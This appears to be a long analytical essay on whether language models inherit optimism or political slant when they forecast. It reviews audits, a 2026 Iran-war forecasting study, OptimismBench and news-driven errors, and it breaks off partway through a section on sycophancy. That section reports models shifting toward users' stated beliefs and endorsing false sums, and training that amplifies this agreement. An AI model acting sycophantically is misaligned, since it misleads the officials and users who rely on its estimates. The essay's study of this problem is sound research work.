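Auditors who score chatbots for accuracy have to decide which answers are accurate, and they may have a side. *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, by the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua and the group OpenBabylon, audits 27 models using answer options that run from pro-Ukrainian to pro-Russian. The pro-Ukrainian option will often be the accurate one, but Ukraine's government has the usual wartime reasons to overstate its successes. Some disputes, such as when the war began, depend on definitions. Both 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, and 2022 are defensible answers, and Russia Matters reports that most of the chatbots it asked chose 2022, while a Ukrainian one chose 2014.

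Chupilkin labels the statements by the argument they support, not by whether they are true. Some raise mainly legal questions, such as whether international recognition of Ukraine's borders supports its claim to Crimea. Others, such as what a fair peace would require, are partly about values, and for these an even-handed account of the positions makes more sense. An auditor who combines both kinds in one score cannot tell a model that gets the law right from one that takes sides on values.

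Telling a model to be neutral doesn't solve the problem. Bladon and Bent instructed Qwen 2.5 to answer as neutrally as possible, and its odds in favour of China fell from about 22:1 to 4:1. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, also found that simple instructions like this had a limited effect on models' accounts of historical events. An instruction that worked might push a model toward false balance on the factual questions.

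Taking the midpoint between a hopeful source and a gloomy one is just as unreliable. If a mediator says a ceasefire is close and a delegate says it is impossible, a model that splits the difference will put the chance near 50%, but only 20 of the 100 comparable talks in the invented record led to a ceasefire.

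## Models following the 2026 Iran war as it unfolded

Testing whether a model is too hopeful requires forecasts made before anyone knows the outcome. Most of the audits did not attempt this test. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) collected such forecasts for the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They gave five models the news available at 11 points between 27 February and 6 March and asked what would happen next. The first set of news ended just before the strikes and included upbeat reports from Oman, which was mediating between Washington and Tehran. This is the published evidence closest to the ministry example.

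### Eleven files of news

Li and colleagues chose the 11 points from news coverage and interviews with five people in the Middle East about the moments they remembered most vividly. The points include the first strikes, Qatar's halt to gas production and an Iranian apology to neighbouring countries. The researchers wrote 42 questions that later events could settle, such as whether Iran would retaliate, with three to five for each point. They also asked the same five open questions at every point, including how and when the conflict might end.

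The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash (actually a preview of the lighter Flash-Lite), Qwen3.5-35B and Kimi K2.5. Newer models have since overtaken them. Each model answered each question once, in a fresh conversation, and ended its answer with a probability.

The articles came from 12 outlets, among them Reuters, the BBC, Al Jazeera and Fox News. The pool grew from 158 articles on 27 February to 1,787 on 6 March. Each file listed the newest articles first and stopped at about 120,000 tokens, so the later files left out older coverage. The researchers removed articles with matching titles. They kept different outlets' reports of the same event because a real forecaster would face the same repetition, so a mediator's remark could appear many times.

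The researchers also cut off every article after 2,000 characters, roughly 330 words. News stories usually open with the latest statement and leave background and doubts for later, so this may have removed some caveats.

### The day before the strikes

On 27 February the file included Omani mediators' reports of "significant progress" in talks in Geneva. Li and colleagues asked whether the United States was likely to strike Iran and, separately, whether it could prioritize sanctions or diplomacy over military action.

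On the second question, GPT-5.4's answer was that the reported progress showed Washington had not given up on diplomacy and that the American military build-up was leverage. Gemini's forecast was that the United States would keep its forces in place as a threat while it pushed for a narrow deal. Claude's answer gave diplomacy a much lower chance, on the grounds that the build-up had gone too far for President Trump to back down without losing credibility, and the strikes came the next day.

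The paper reports scores instead of the models' probabilities, but each score is 1 minus the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so anyone who knows the outcome can calculate the probability. Gemini scored 0.35 on the diplomacy question. Since the United States attacked, Gemini must have given diplomacy a 65% chance. The table shows the probabilities calculated this way for six questions. The paper doesn't list the outcomes, so the "no" in the last four rows is inferred from the answers it quotes.

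| Date and event | Kimi | Qwen | GPT-5.4 | Claude | Gemini | Happened by mid-March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Feb: US strikes Iran | 85% | 80% | 75% | 90% | 75% | Yes |
| 27 Feb: US puts sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force | 41% | 60% | 60% | 36% | 65% | No |
| 28 Feb: Iran's retaliation stays symbolic | 25% | 25% | 30% | 18% | 20% | No |
| 1 March: Britain becomes directly involved | 20% | 15% | 55% | 18% | 65% | No |
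| 2 March: Iran withdraws from nuclear non-proliferation commitments | 85% | 85% | 80% | 66% | 95% | No |
| 6 March: fighting begins to ease | 25% | 25% | 40% | 12% | 15% | No |

Three of the five models put the chance of diplomacy above 50%, yet all five had put the chance of strikes at 75% or more. Every model's two answers add up to more than 100%, and GPT-5.4's add up to 135%. The answers can be consistent, because neither question had a deadline and a government can try diplomacy first and bomb later. But an official who asked only about diplomacy would have been far more hopeful than one who asked only about strikes.

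The models received the same file with both questions, so the Omani reports cannot fully explain the difference. The wording probably contributed, because asking "Could the United States prioritize" diplomacy prompts a model to look for ways it might, and the mediators' statements supplied one. When the researchers asked on the same day for the most probable route to de-escalation, all five models, including Claude, which had put the chance of strikes at 90%, described a fairly quick and clean settlement.

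The news also contained evidence that pointed toward war. Answering a question about 28 February, Qwen listed American staff leaving Jerusalem, Britain withdrawing diplomats from Iran, the shipping company Maersk diverting vessels, and a source who put the chance of military action at 90%. These signs weren't conclusive, since a government that is bluffing may also move staff. But they deserved more weight than another report of progress, because moving people and ships is expensive and a mediator can express optimism without spending anything.

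Li and colleagues' results don't establish whether GPT-5.4 and Gemini inherited the mediators' optimism. GPT-5.4 cited the progress reports, which is some evidence that they influenced it. But a model's stated reasons are an imperfect guide to what produced its answer, and Li and colleagues never ran the same question without the Omani reports. A large drop from GPT-5.4's 60% without them would have been strong evidence of inherited slant. Repeating each version several times would also show how much the answers vary by chance.

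Nor do the strikes prove that 60% was too high, since a single outcome can't settle that.

### Threats and rumours

Li and colleagues also credit the models with reasoning beyond rhetoric. In June 2025 Israel and the United States had bombed Iran in a war that lasted 12 days and stayed fairly contained. Despite this reassuring precedent, the models gave a broader campaign a 65% to 85% chance on 28 February 2026. Several gave as a reason that Iran, having survived one American attack, was now less afraid of a full war.

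In the paper's other main example, Iranian officials were threatening a regional war, but the models mostly discounted this and predicted measured retaliation against military targets. GPT-5.4 wrote that Iran was unlikely to close the Strait of Hormuz completely, partly because doing so would hurt its own economy. Claude put the chance of full closure at 20% to 35%. Within days the strait was effectively closed and the war involved nine countries. The same scepticism that protects a reader from a mediator's optimism can make a forecast too hopeful when the speaker is threatening war.

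Outspoken figures in the file may also have influenced forecasts about Britain. Gemini gave British involvement a 65% chance and cited pressure from opposition politicians such as Nigel Farage, who wanted Britain to join the attack. Claude pointed out that Britain had stayed out of the first strikes and had no warships in the Gulf. The paper groups GPT-5.4 with Claude as having reasoned from military facts, but GPT-5.4's score implies a 55% chance of British involvement, much closer to Gemini's figure. The researchers sorted the reasoning by reading the answers and choosing representative passages, and this mismatch shows that a good passage can misrepresent a forecast.

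Of the 42 questions, the models did worst on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, and their error was alarmist. They put the chance at 66% to 95%, but Iran had not withdrawn by mid-March. Claude gave the 66% estimate even though it called a formal withdrawal unlikely in the near term, perhaps because it counted lesser steps. The study therefore doesn't support a general claim that models are too hopeful about war. It also wasn't designed to test that claim, since only six of the questions are directly about restraint or a move toward peace, and four of those concern a single day.

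On 6 March, after rumours surfaced that Iranian intelligence was secretly contacting the CIA about a ceasefire, the models gave the fighting only a 12% to 40% chance of easing. According to Claude, so many leaders were dead that nobody in Tehran had clear authority to negotiate. Iranian units were also operating under decentralized command, according to Gemini, so local commanders might ignore an order to stop.

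The models disagreed much more about whether Iran could begin pursuing talks. Their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.80, so their probabilities differed by up to 55 points. If the researchers recorded that Iran had not begun pursuing talks, the most hopeful models were Gemini (75%) and GPT-5.4 (65%), the two they had singled out on 27 February. Those two were the most doubtful if the researchers recorded that it had.

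Comparing the two dates cannot show that the models had become better at handling hopeful reports, because there was far more evidence against the ceasefire rumour than there had been against the Omani reports. By 6 March a week of bombing filled the news, and the file was too long to include all the coverage from before the war.

### From a quick settlement to a long war

The answers to the open question about how the conflict would end show most clearly how the forecasts changed. Li and colleagues read them all and summarized the dominant prediction for each period, treating Qwen and Kimi together.

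| Model | 27–28 February | 1–3 March | 6 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | First de-escalation in 1–4 weeks, interim deal in 1–3 months | Informal pause in 1–3 weeks, fragile stability in 1–3 months | First real de-escalation in 2–4 weeks, then a frozen conflict |
| Claude | Combat, then a ceasefire framework, in 2–8 weeks | Pause from exhaustion in 3–8 weeks, early talks in 3–6 months | Formal framework in 6–12 weeks |
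| Gemini | Decisive period of 2–4 weeks, transfer of power in 1–3 months | Intense combat ends in 4–8 weeks | Intense pressure for 4–8 weeks, hostilities end in 3–6 months |
| Qwen and Kimi | De-escalation and political transition in 2–6 weeks | Pause and negotiated de-escalation in 4–8 weeks | De-escalation in 4–8 weeks, then a frozen conflict |

The paper describes a shift from rapid containment to a long war of attrition. The models' explanations changed a great deal. Before the strikes the explanations covered deals and technical talks, and by 6 March they described an untidy, unwritten truce forced on both sides by economic pain and shortages of interceptor missiles. The forecast dates changed less, with GPT-5.4's estimate for a first pause going from 1–4 weeks to 1–3 and then to 2–4.

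Something similar happened when the researchers asked whether the conflict would become a global war. No model ever predicted a direct war between major nuclear powers, and none has happened. But as oil and air traffic suffered, the models stopped using "global" only for fighting between great powers and began to describe a regional war with global effects. Their descriptions became much darker in a way that their yes-or-no answers didn't show.

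The timelines can be checked against later events. According to ACAPS's *Four scenarios for the US Israel Iran regional conflict* (2026), a truce brokered by Pakistan paused the fighting on 8 April. That was 39 days after the first strikes. All of Qwen's and Kimi's windows included that date, as did Claude's first two. All three of GPT-5.4's windows ended too early, the last by only a few days. Gemini's first window also ended too early, but its later ones included the date. Some of these hits were easy, since a window of two to eight weeks covers many possible truce dates.

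The models did worse on lasting peace. On 6 March Claude expected a formal framework by the end of May at the latest. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum calling for a permanent end to hostilities in June, so the forecast was too optimistic about the signing by a few weeks, and more so about what followed. Holland and Alashray (2026) reported on 11 July, in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, that Trump had declared the June ceasefire finished. In August, Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts since February that had paused the fighting without producing a lasting agreement.

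Gemini's prediction that hostilities would end within three to six months was also wrong. In early December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that talks had stalled and that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at first. The American naval blockade had redirected 163 commercial vessels, according to US military figures in CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. GPT-5.4, Qwen and Kimi came closest by predicting a "frozen conflict", although the fighting had not stopped.

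Whether people's forecasts were right also depended on what counted as the end of the war. In late March, Fortune (2026) reported Trump's insistence that the war would last up to six weeks and a Wall Street analyst's estimate of six months or longer. The April truce came within Trump's six weeks, so he was right if any pause counts as the end. Nine months on, the analyst looks much closer. ACLED, a group that tracks armed conflict, wrote in its April *Middle East Overview* (2026) that the war had paused but its core strategic questions remained unresolved.

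The question's wording may also have made the models' answers sound more hopeful than the forecasts behind them. The researchers asked for "the most probable pathway to de-escalation or resolution" and a realistic timeline, which presupposes that such a pathway exists. A model could have answered that no resolution was likely for years, but the wording encouraged answers that named a date.

Human analysts had reached a similar view by March, when ACLED's *Middle East Special Issue* (2026) warned that the war could last longer than Washington had anticipated, so the models' growing pessimism does not show unusual foresight. The models were reading news that quoted analysts, and they may have inherited both this pessimism and the earlier hope from it.

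### What the scores leave out

Across all the questions, the five models averaged 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and a constant answer of 50% scores 0.5. They did best on economic questions, such as whether gas prices would rise (0.79), and worst on political signalling and on whether the war would draw in more countries (0.67 for each). Li and colleagues call this measure "calibration consistency", but it rewards overconfidence, so it doesn't measure calibration as forecasters use the word. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.58 on average, while one who says 100% scores 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate a score and advise against using the results to rank models.

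The short observation period matters even more. The researchers counted an event as having occurred if it had happened by the time they wrote the paper, which is dated 18 March. They allowed at least a week for each question and warn that a longer period could change some results. On whether the fighting would begin to ease, for example, the five models averaged 0.77 because the war was still intense in mid-March. Had the researchers waited until the truce three weeks later, the same answers would have averaged 0.23, and Claude's forecast of a 12% chance of easing would have gone from the best to the worst.

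The models also seem to have had information from after the dates they were asked about. They could not have learned it in training, which ended before the war began, but the news files they were given may have contained it. In its answer for the first strikes on 28 February, printed in full in the appendix, Claude names Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's new supreme leader and describes Iranian missile attacks on American bases in five countries. The file should have ended before either event. News sites often update a page without changing its original date, so a page downloaded later can contain later news.

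All five models received the same file, and neither event appears in the four answers printed beside Claude's. If the 27 February file had a similar leak, that might partly explain Claude's low estimate for diplomacy. Nothing in the quoted answers from that day suggests a leak, and searching the file for later events would show whether there was one.

Qwen had a different problem with dates. Its reasoning described the articles as "simulated future news from 2026", then included a reminder to treat them as real. A model that treats news as possibly fictional may forecast what would make sense in a story. Models in a ministry's own system could treat any event more recent than their training the same way.

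### When news makes a forecast worse

The Iran study did not test how the models forecast without news. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) compared forecasts made with and without news, but on other events. They collected about 10,000 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, covering January to July 2025, filtered out trivial ones, and sampled 150, with 25 in each of six categories. Four models answered each question twice, once with only the question and its date, and once with up to ten news excerpts from before that date added.

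The news helped every model on finance and helped none on geopolitics. The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers.

| Model | Geopolitics, no news | Geopolitics, with news | Finance, no news | Finance, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 84% | 56% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 76% | 40% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 80% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 80% | 48% | 52% |

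With 25 questions per category, each question is worth 4 percentage points. GPT-4.1's drop in geopolitics therefore amounts to three questions, and Claude's and DeepSeek's to one each, which could easily be chance. GPT-4.1's gain of seven questions in finance is harder to attribute to chance. These models are also older than the ones in the Iran study.

If the difference is real, the type of question may explain it. A question about a share price depends heavily on the current price, which the news supplies. Many geopolitical questions ask whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline, and the answer is usually no. A model with no news can do well on these questions by assuming nothing will change, while news excerpts are mostly about what might change.

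Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but some of them cannot be right. The paper lists a score of 0.40 for GPT-4.1 on yes-or-no questions, 88% of which it answered correctly. With that accuracy, the score can be no worse than 0.34 if the model always chose the answer it rated more likely. The scoring may sometimes have treated a model's confidence in "no" as its probability of "yes", so the accuracy figures are a safer guide.

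They name three ways news misled models. The first, **rumour overweighting**, is treating speculation as established fact, and it is the closest of the three to source optimism. Their example is a question from April 2025 about whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, which did not happen. The main text describes a model that switched from a confident "no" to "yes" after reading headlines about a likely increase. But the full record in the appendix shows that the model answered "no" both times, while its estimated chance of such a tariff rose from 12% to 42%.

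Even that rise may have been reasonable. According to the excerpts, some reports already put the tariff at 145%, so a small further increase would take it past 150%. The model without news lacked this information. A forecaster who learned it should have raised the estimate, though perhaps not all the way to 42%.

The second is **recency bias**, or giving the latest news too much weight compared with longer experience. A model was asked whether the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, it estimated a 34% chance. Given news that the index had just returned to 6,000 and that strategists were raising their targets, it estimated 54%, but the index was not above 6,050 that day. Here too the news included a fact needed for the forecast, the current level of the index, and a 54% forecast that turns out wrong is not a serious error.

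The third, which they call **definition drift**, happens when the retrieved text changes how a model interprets the question. One model was asked when applications would open for MATS, an academic programme, but it received articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show and answered about that. A ministry's search for "the Geneva talks" could go wrong in the same way, because Geneva hosts many negotiations.

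Karkar and Chopra say that models often make the first two errors, but they illustrate each with a single case and don't count how many of the 150 questions each affected. They also don't report whether the news pushed the geopolitical forecasts toward hoped-for or feared outcomes. In their examples, it raised the estimates for both a rising stock market and a punishing tariff, so news may make whatever it discusses look more likely. If so, the effect would look the same as optimism when most of the reports are about a possible deal.

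## Optimism in a model's own probability estimates

The models in the Iran study answered from files of news, so any optimism in their forecasts could have come from those files. A model's training might also make it optimistic before it reads any reports. Researchers can test for this by describing an uncertain situation in a few neutral sentences and asking the model for a probability. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) did this with 16 models in *OptimismBench* and reported that 14 were optimistic. Their measure can't support that conclusion, although some of their other results are useful.

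### Sixty situations, two questions each

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, small businesses, home life, health habits, public policy and work projects. None is about a war. In one, a student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes but finds some topics less familiar than others. Each model gave the probability that the student passes and, in a separate conversation, the probability that the student does not pass. From the two answers, in percent, Cho and Koshiyama calculated a score they call Skew:

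$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) - (100 - P(\text{failure}))$$

They interpret a positive Skew as optimism. GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu, had the highest average Skew, at +16.6, and GPT-5.4 had +10.0. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative scores. The scores differed much more between models than between languages. Newer models have since superseded all 16 models tested.

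When a scenario stated the base rate, for example that a programme accepts 25% of applicants, every model repeated the figure and the Skew was zero.

### Answers that add up to more than 100

The formula is easier to understand when rearranged:

$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) + P(\text{failure}) - 100$$

Swapping success and failure leaves Skew unchanged, but a measure of optimism should change sign when the hoped-for outcome is reversed. For example, a model that gives a ceasefire a 60% chance and no ceasefire a 60% chance has a Skew of +20. If Skew measured optimism, the model would be optimistic from the viewpoint of both an official who wants a ceasefire and a general who doesn't.

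Suppose that half of the students in the exam scenario pass. A model that answers 80% for passing and 20% for failing overestimates the chance of passing by 30 points, but its Skew is 80 + 20 − 100 = 0. A model that answers 50% for passing and 70% for failing overestimates the risk of failure, yet its Skew is +20, which counts as optimistic.

The paper's opening example has the same problem. A model rates a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%, and Cho and Koshiyama present the missing 15 points as the kind of distortion their benchmark detects. The Skew is 70 + 15 − 100 = −15, so the benchmark would label the model pessimistic, even though it considers success far likelier than failure. The appendix confirms that they scored answers this way. GPT-5.4 gives the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, and they score the pair at −8 and call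 it pessimistic.

Cho and Koshiyama also split the Skew into two parts, the average distances of the success and failure answers from 50. They define "classical optimism" as success above 50 and failure below it, and none of the six models they analysed this way meets that definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro meet their definition of pessimism, with success below 50 and failure above it, but both are among the 14 models classed as optimistic. The last column of the table gives one estimate of success, the average of the success answer and 100 minus the failure answer.

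| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Combined estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47.3% |

The combined estimates are all close together, and Sonnet, the supposed pessimist, is slightly more optimistic than Haiku or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Whether any of the six models is too optimistic depends on how often such students pass and such shops succeed. All six would be too optimistic if the true average were 40% and too pessimistic if it were 60%. Settling this would require measuring signed bias against real outcomes, which these invented scenarios don't have.

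In the headline result, 14 of the 16 models gave two opposite outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. This error could mislead an official, because a model that inflates the probability of whichever outcome the question names will give a hopeful answer to someone who asks about a ceasefire and a gloomy one to someone who asks about a collapse. GPT-5.4 may have done this on the eve of the Iran war, when its probabilities for strikes and diplomacy added up to 135%.

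In a smaller pilot, Cho and Koshiyama applied the formula to seven models' ratings of how significant the opportunities and risks in a scenario were. They interpreted the models' scores, which all fell between +16 and +42, as optimism. But a scenario can contain both a large opportunity and a large risk, so these ratings need not add up to 100.

### Why the sums are off

Sums above 100% also occur when neither answer is more hopeful than the other. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked about labels for short texts, such as whether one sentence contradicts another. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote out its probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X", they added up to 105% on average. When the researchers instead measured the probability of "yes" as the model's next word, the average sum was 74%. By the logic of Skew, the same model would count as optimistic under the first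 method and pessimistic under the second.

One possible but unestablished explanation is that models tend to agree with any statement, which would push both answers up. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that five older models leaned toward answering "no" to questions in English. Four of them did so even when "no" meant agreeing with the statement. The models gave one-word answers about legal texts, though, and a model might behave differently when it writes a percentage.

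Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' probability estimates often broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled people's mistakes. More recent models do much better when the evidence is in the prompt. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For every model, the probabilities of the alternatives typically added up to within 2 percentage points of 100%.

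A model's probability estimates can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Potash generated the test items from known odds, so each question had an exact answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash's probabilities typically summed to within 1 point of the correct total, but its answers were further from the truth than those of any other model in the test. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) likewise treats consistency between a statement and its opposite as a separate property from calibration.

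One of Potash's tests resembles the ministry's task. A model read reports from several sources on whether a textile plant would close, along with each source's track record, and estimated the chance of closure. In separate conversations, it estimated the chance that one source was careful, the chance of closure if that source was careful, and the chance of closure if it was careless. The average of the last two estimates, weighted by how likely the source was to be careful or careless, should match the direct estimate. Across all such tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within 2 points of a match on average. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so a ministry could use the gaps to flag doubtful estimates before the outcome is known, but this would not catch a model that was consistently too hopeful.

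### Before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 open-weight models before and after post-training. Skew fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models. They conclude that post-training sets the sign of the bias, but the sign changed in only six of the 11 models. They discarded about 40% of the replies that the two largest Llama models gave before post-training, because their software could not extract an answer from them.

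The comparison is good evidence that post-training changes how models answer probability questions and that the effect differs between model families, but it provides little evidence about hope. Qwen3-14B's Skew went from +16.1 to −0.1, so its answers added up almost perfectly after post-training, yet the model could have become more hopeful, less hopeful or neither. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness while Qwen's put more weight on truthfulness.

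### One extra sentence

Cho and Koshiyama added a single sentence to a scenario and recorded how the model's estimate changed. The result is the most useful finding for a ministry, and it does not depend on Skew. A favourable sentence, such as one saying that a student had answered several practice questions correctly, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, while an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. The two versions' estimates differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

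Some increase is correct, because success on practice questions is evidence that the student will pass. A rise from 50% to 64% treats the sentence as having a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. That may be reasonable for practice questions but too much for a mediator's routine remark, which had a ratio of 1.5 in the earlier invented example. The larger effect of good news doesn't establish optimism either, since the favourable sentences may have been stronger evidence.

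If a summary keeps one encouraging sentence and omits one discouraging sentence, a model that forecasts from the summary could give a very different probability from a model that reads both sentences.

Warning a model about optimism had a smaller effect. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5 to 46.0 (the figures are rounded). They compared this drop with the model's Skew of +10.0 and concluded that the warning removed about a third of the bias.

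The two numbers aren't comparable. If the warning had lowered the success and failure answers by 3.6 points each, Skew would have fallen by 7.2. If the model had instead followed the warning by lowering its estimates of success and raising its estimates of failure by the same amount, Skew would not have changed. Since nobody knows the right answers, the lower estimates may have been less accurate. The test covered only one model, so it is weak evidence about warnings in general.

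### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the missing bad news

Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training text, but *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) tests indirectly whether a model's optimism comes from that text. It compares forecasts by an American model, ChatGPT 4.1, and a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, for 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Over two years, the Chinese media in the paper's databases published an average of 26.9 articles about each company, with more bad news than good. The American media published an average of 1.7, with slightly more good news than bad. Training a model mostly on American sources would therefore have left out much of the bad news.

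The models received each company's name and stock code and predicted its share price and earnings per share for 31 December 2024, about six months after their training data ended. ChatGPT's price forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, a gap equal to 12.5% of the average actual price. Its earnings forecasts were also higher, and its descriptions of the companies were more positive.

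Unlike the exam scenarios, these forecasts can be checked against outcomes. The paper's averages imply a mean forecast of about 22.0 yuan for ChatGPT and 19.6 for DeepSeek, against an actual mean of 19.3. ChatGPT's forecasts for these companies on that date were too optimistic, and its errors were larger on average than DeepSeek's.

Several further tests link the gap to news coverage:

- The gap was larger for companies whose bad news had appeared mainly in Chinese media.
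- It was about 30% smaller for prices, and 55% smaller for earnings, when a company was also listed on an American exchange.
- It disappeared when both models received summaries of two years of Chinese articles about each company. ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 yuan, while DeepSeek's average barely moved.
- There was no significant gap for American companies, or for 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names.

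Letting the models search the web cut the price gap by 78% but did not close it. A ministry should therefore not assume that a search tool will find the local reporting that a model missed in training.

News missing from the training text can also make a model's forecasts too pessimistic. Using a statistical model, Cao and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's price forecast was about 0.7 yuan *lower* than DeepSeek's when a company's good news had appeared only in Chinese media. The abstract of the 2025 version of their paper, reproduced by the investment firm Alpha Architect, mentioned only missing bad news. In the current version, they conclude that the bias is "not inherently optimistic" and that nobody can predict its direction without knowing what the training text lacks.

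In slides that respond to the paper and share its title, *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Zhang (2026) points out that the study used one forecast date and mainly one pair of models. The single date is a serious limitation because a rise in the whole Chinese market before December would have lifted thousands of share prices together, which might have made the more optimistic model look more accurate. Zhang also calculates that DeepSeek's average price error was 8.83 yuan, more than 40% of the average forecast, and that its average earnings error was about 2.7 yuan per share, over four times the average actual earnings. The size of the earnings error suggests a problem with the data or the scoring, so the price results are safer to rely on.

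Cao and colleagues argue that the Chinese articles were absent from ChatGPT's training text, because part of the gap would have remained if the model had learned them weakly. This inference is shaky because a model may rely on documents in its context over anything it learned earlier, in which case supplying the articles would close the gap whether or not they were in the training text.

### From share prices to wars

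The study is the closest natural test of optimism inherited in training because it compares forecasts about the same companies from models trained on different news and checks them against real outcomes. Waight and colleagues' experiment gives stronger evidence of causation because they controlled the text, training Llama 2 on scripted Chinese articles. But it measured favourable answers about a government rather than forecasts. In an audit across countries, the same researchers found that models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That result is a correlation, and it doesn't show whether models would overestimate a government's chances of winning a war.

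Financial forecasts are easier to test than forecasts about wars. Companies publish accounts, thousands of them can be compared on one day, and each forecast can be checked against an exact share price. Wars are few, and people may disagree for months about whether one has ended. A model could well have missed discouraging reports in Persian or Pashto, but it could equally have missed encouraging ones, so the Chinese result gives no reason to expect optimism about any particular war.

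Some of the optimism may also reach human forecasters. After ChatGPT's release, analysts at American brokerages became slightly more optimistic about Chinese companies relative to analysts in China, mostly where bad news was missing from American media. Cao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they don't know which analysts used ChatGPT.

The remedy that worked in the study would be harder to apply in a war. Cao and colleagues could give ChatGPT the missing news because Chinese journalists had already written it. When fighting or censorship keeps reporters out of a town, there may be no local articles to add.

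## Experiments on models that tell users what they hope

The tests of models' own optimism described each situation neutrally and gave no sign of what the reader wanted. Real users may reveal this in their prompts. An adviser might mention having spent months on a peace initiative, and a sycophantic model would then raise its estimate of a deal. Researchers have repeatedly shown that models shift toward what users believe, but there is much less evidence on whether they shift toward what users only hope, which is the more important question for crisis summaries.

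### How approval can reward agreement

Much post-training relies on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

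Raters can reward agreement without meaning to. The Asser Institute (2025), a Dutch centre for international law, notes that people give higher ratings to answers that match their own beliefs. A rater with a few minutes per answer may also be unable to check whether the unwelcome answer is the accurate one.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a hopeful draft or a sober one, and raters prefer the hopeful draft 60% of the time. In the textbook version of RLHF, the result is:

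$$\text{odds of the hopeful draft after training} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{k}$$

Here *k* measures how heavily training weights the reward relative to the penalty. If *k* is 5 (an invented value), the odds rise from 1 to about 7.6, so the model writes the hopeful draft 88% of the time. The direction of the change depends on what raters like, and if they had preferred the sober draft by the same margin, the hopeful one would have fallen to 12%. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) cite a similar formal result by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia that RLHF amplifies sycophancy through the link between endorsing a user's beliefs and earning a high learned reward.

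Sycophancy probably has causes other than training on human approval. In 2022 Perez and colleagues gave models a user's biography and then asked a political question. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, reports that the models tended to give the opinion expected of someone with that background, and that larger models did so more. The survey calls the exact cause of sycophancy unclear. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) also found that sycophancy increased with size in Google's PaLM models. It increased further with instruction tuning, which trains a model on worked examples of tasks and doesn't require anyone to rate the model's answers. The models also agreed with false sums that a user had endorsed, though they could recognize those sums as false when no user had endorsed them.

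OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of sycophancy and later used a reward signal to discourage it, according to a document cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026). However, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, in a *Nature* article cited in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026).

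### When a shift is reasonable

Studies of sycophancy measure different behaviors. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, endorsing what a user did in a personal conflict, supporting a user's politics, and failing to question how a user framed a request for advice. A model could avoid one of these behaviors and still show another.

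The prompts differ too. An official asking about a ceasefire could reveal a preference in any of these ways:

| What the official reveals | Example |
|---|---|
| A view | "I think a ceasefire is close. How likely is one within a month?" |
| An objection to the model's answer | "That's far too low." |
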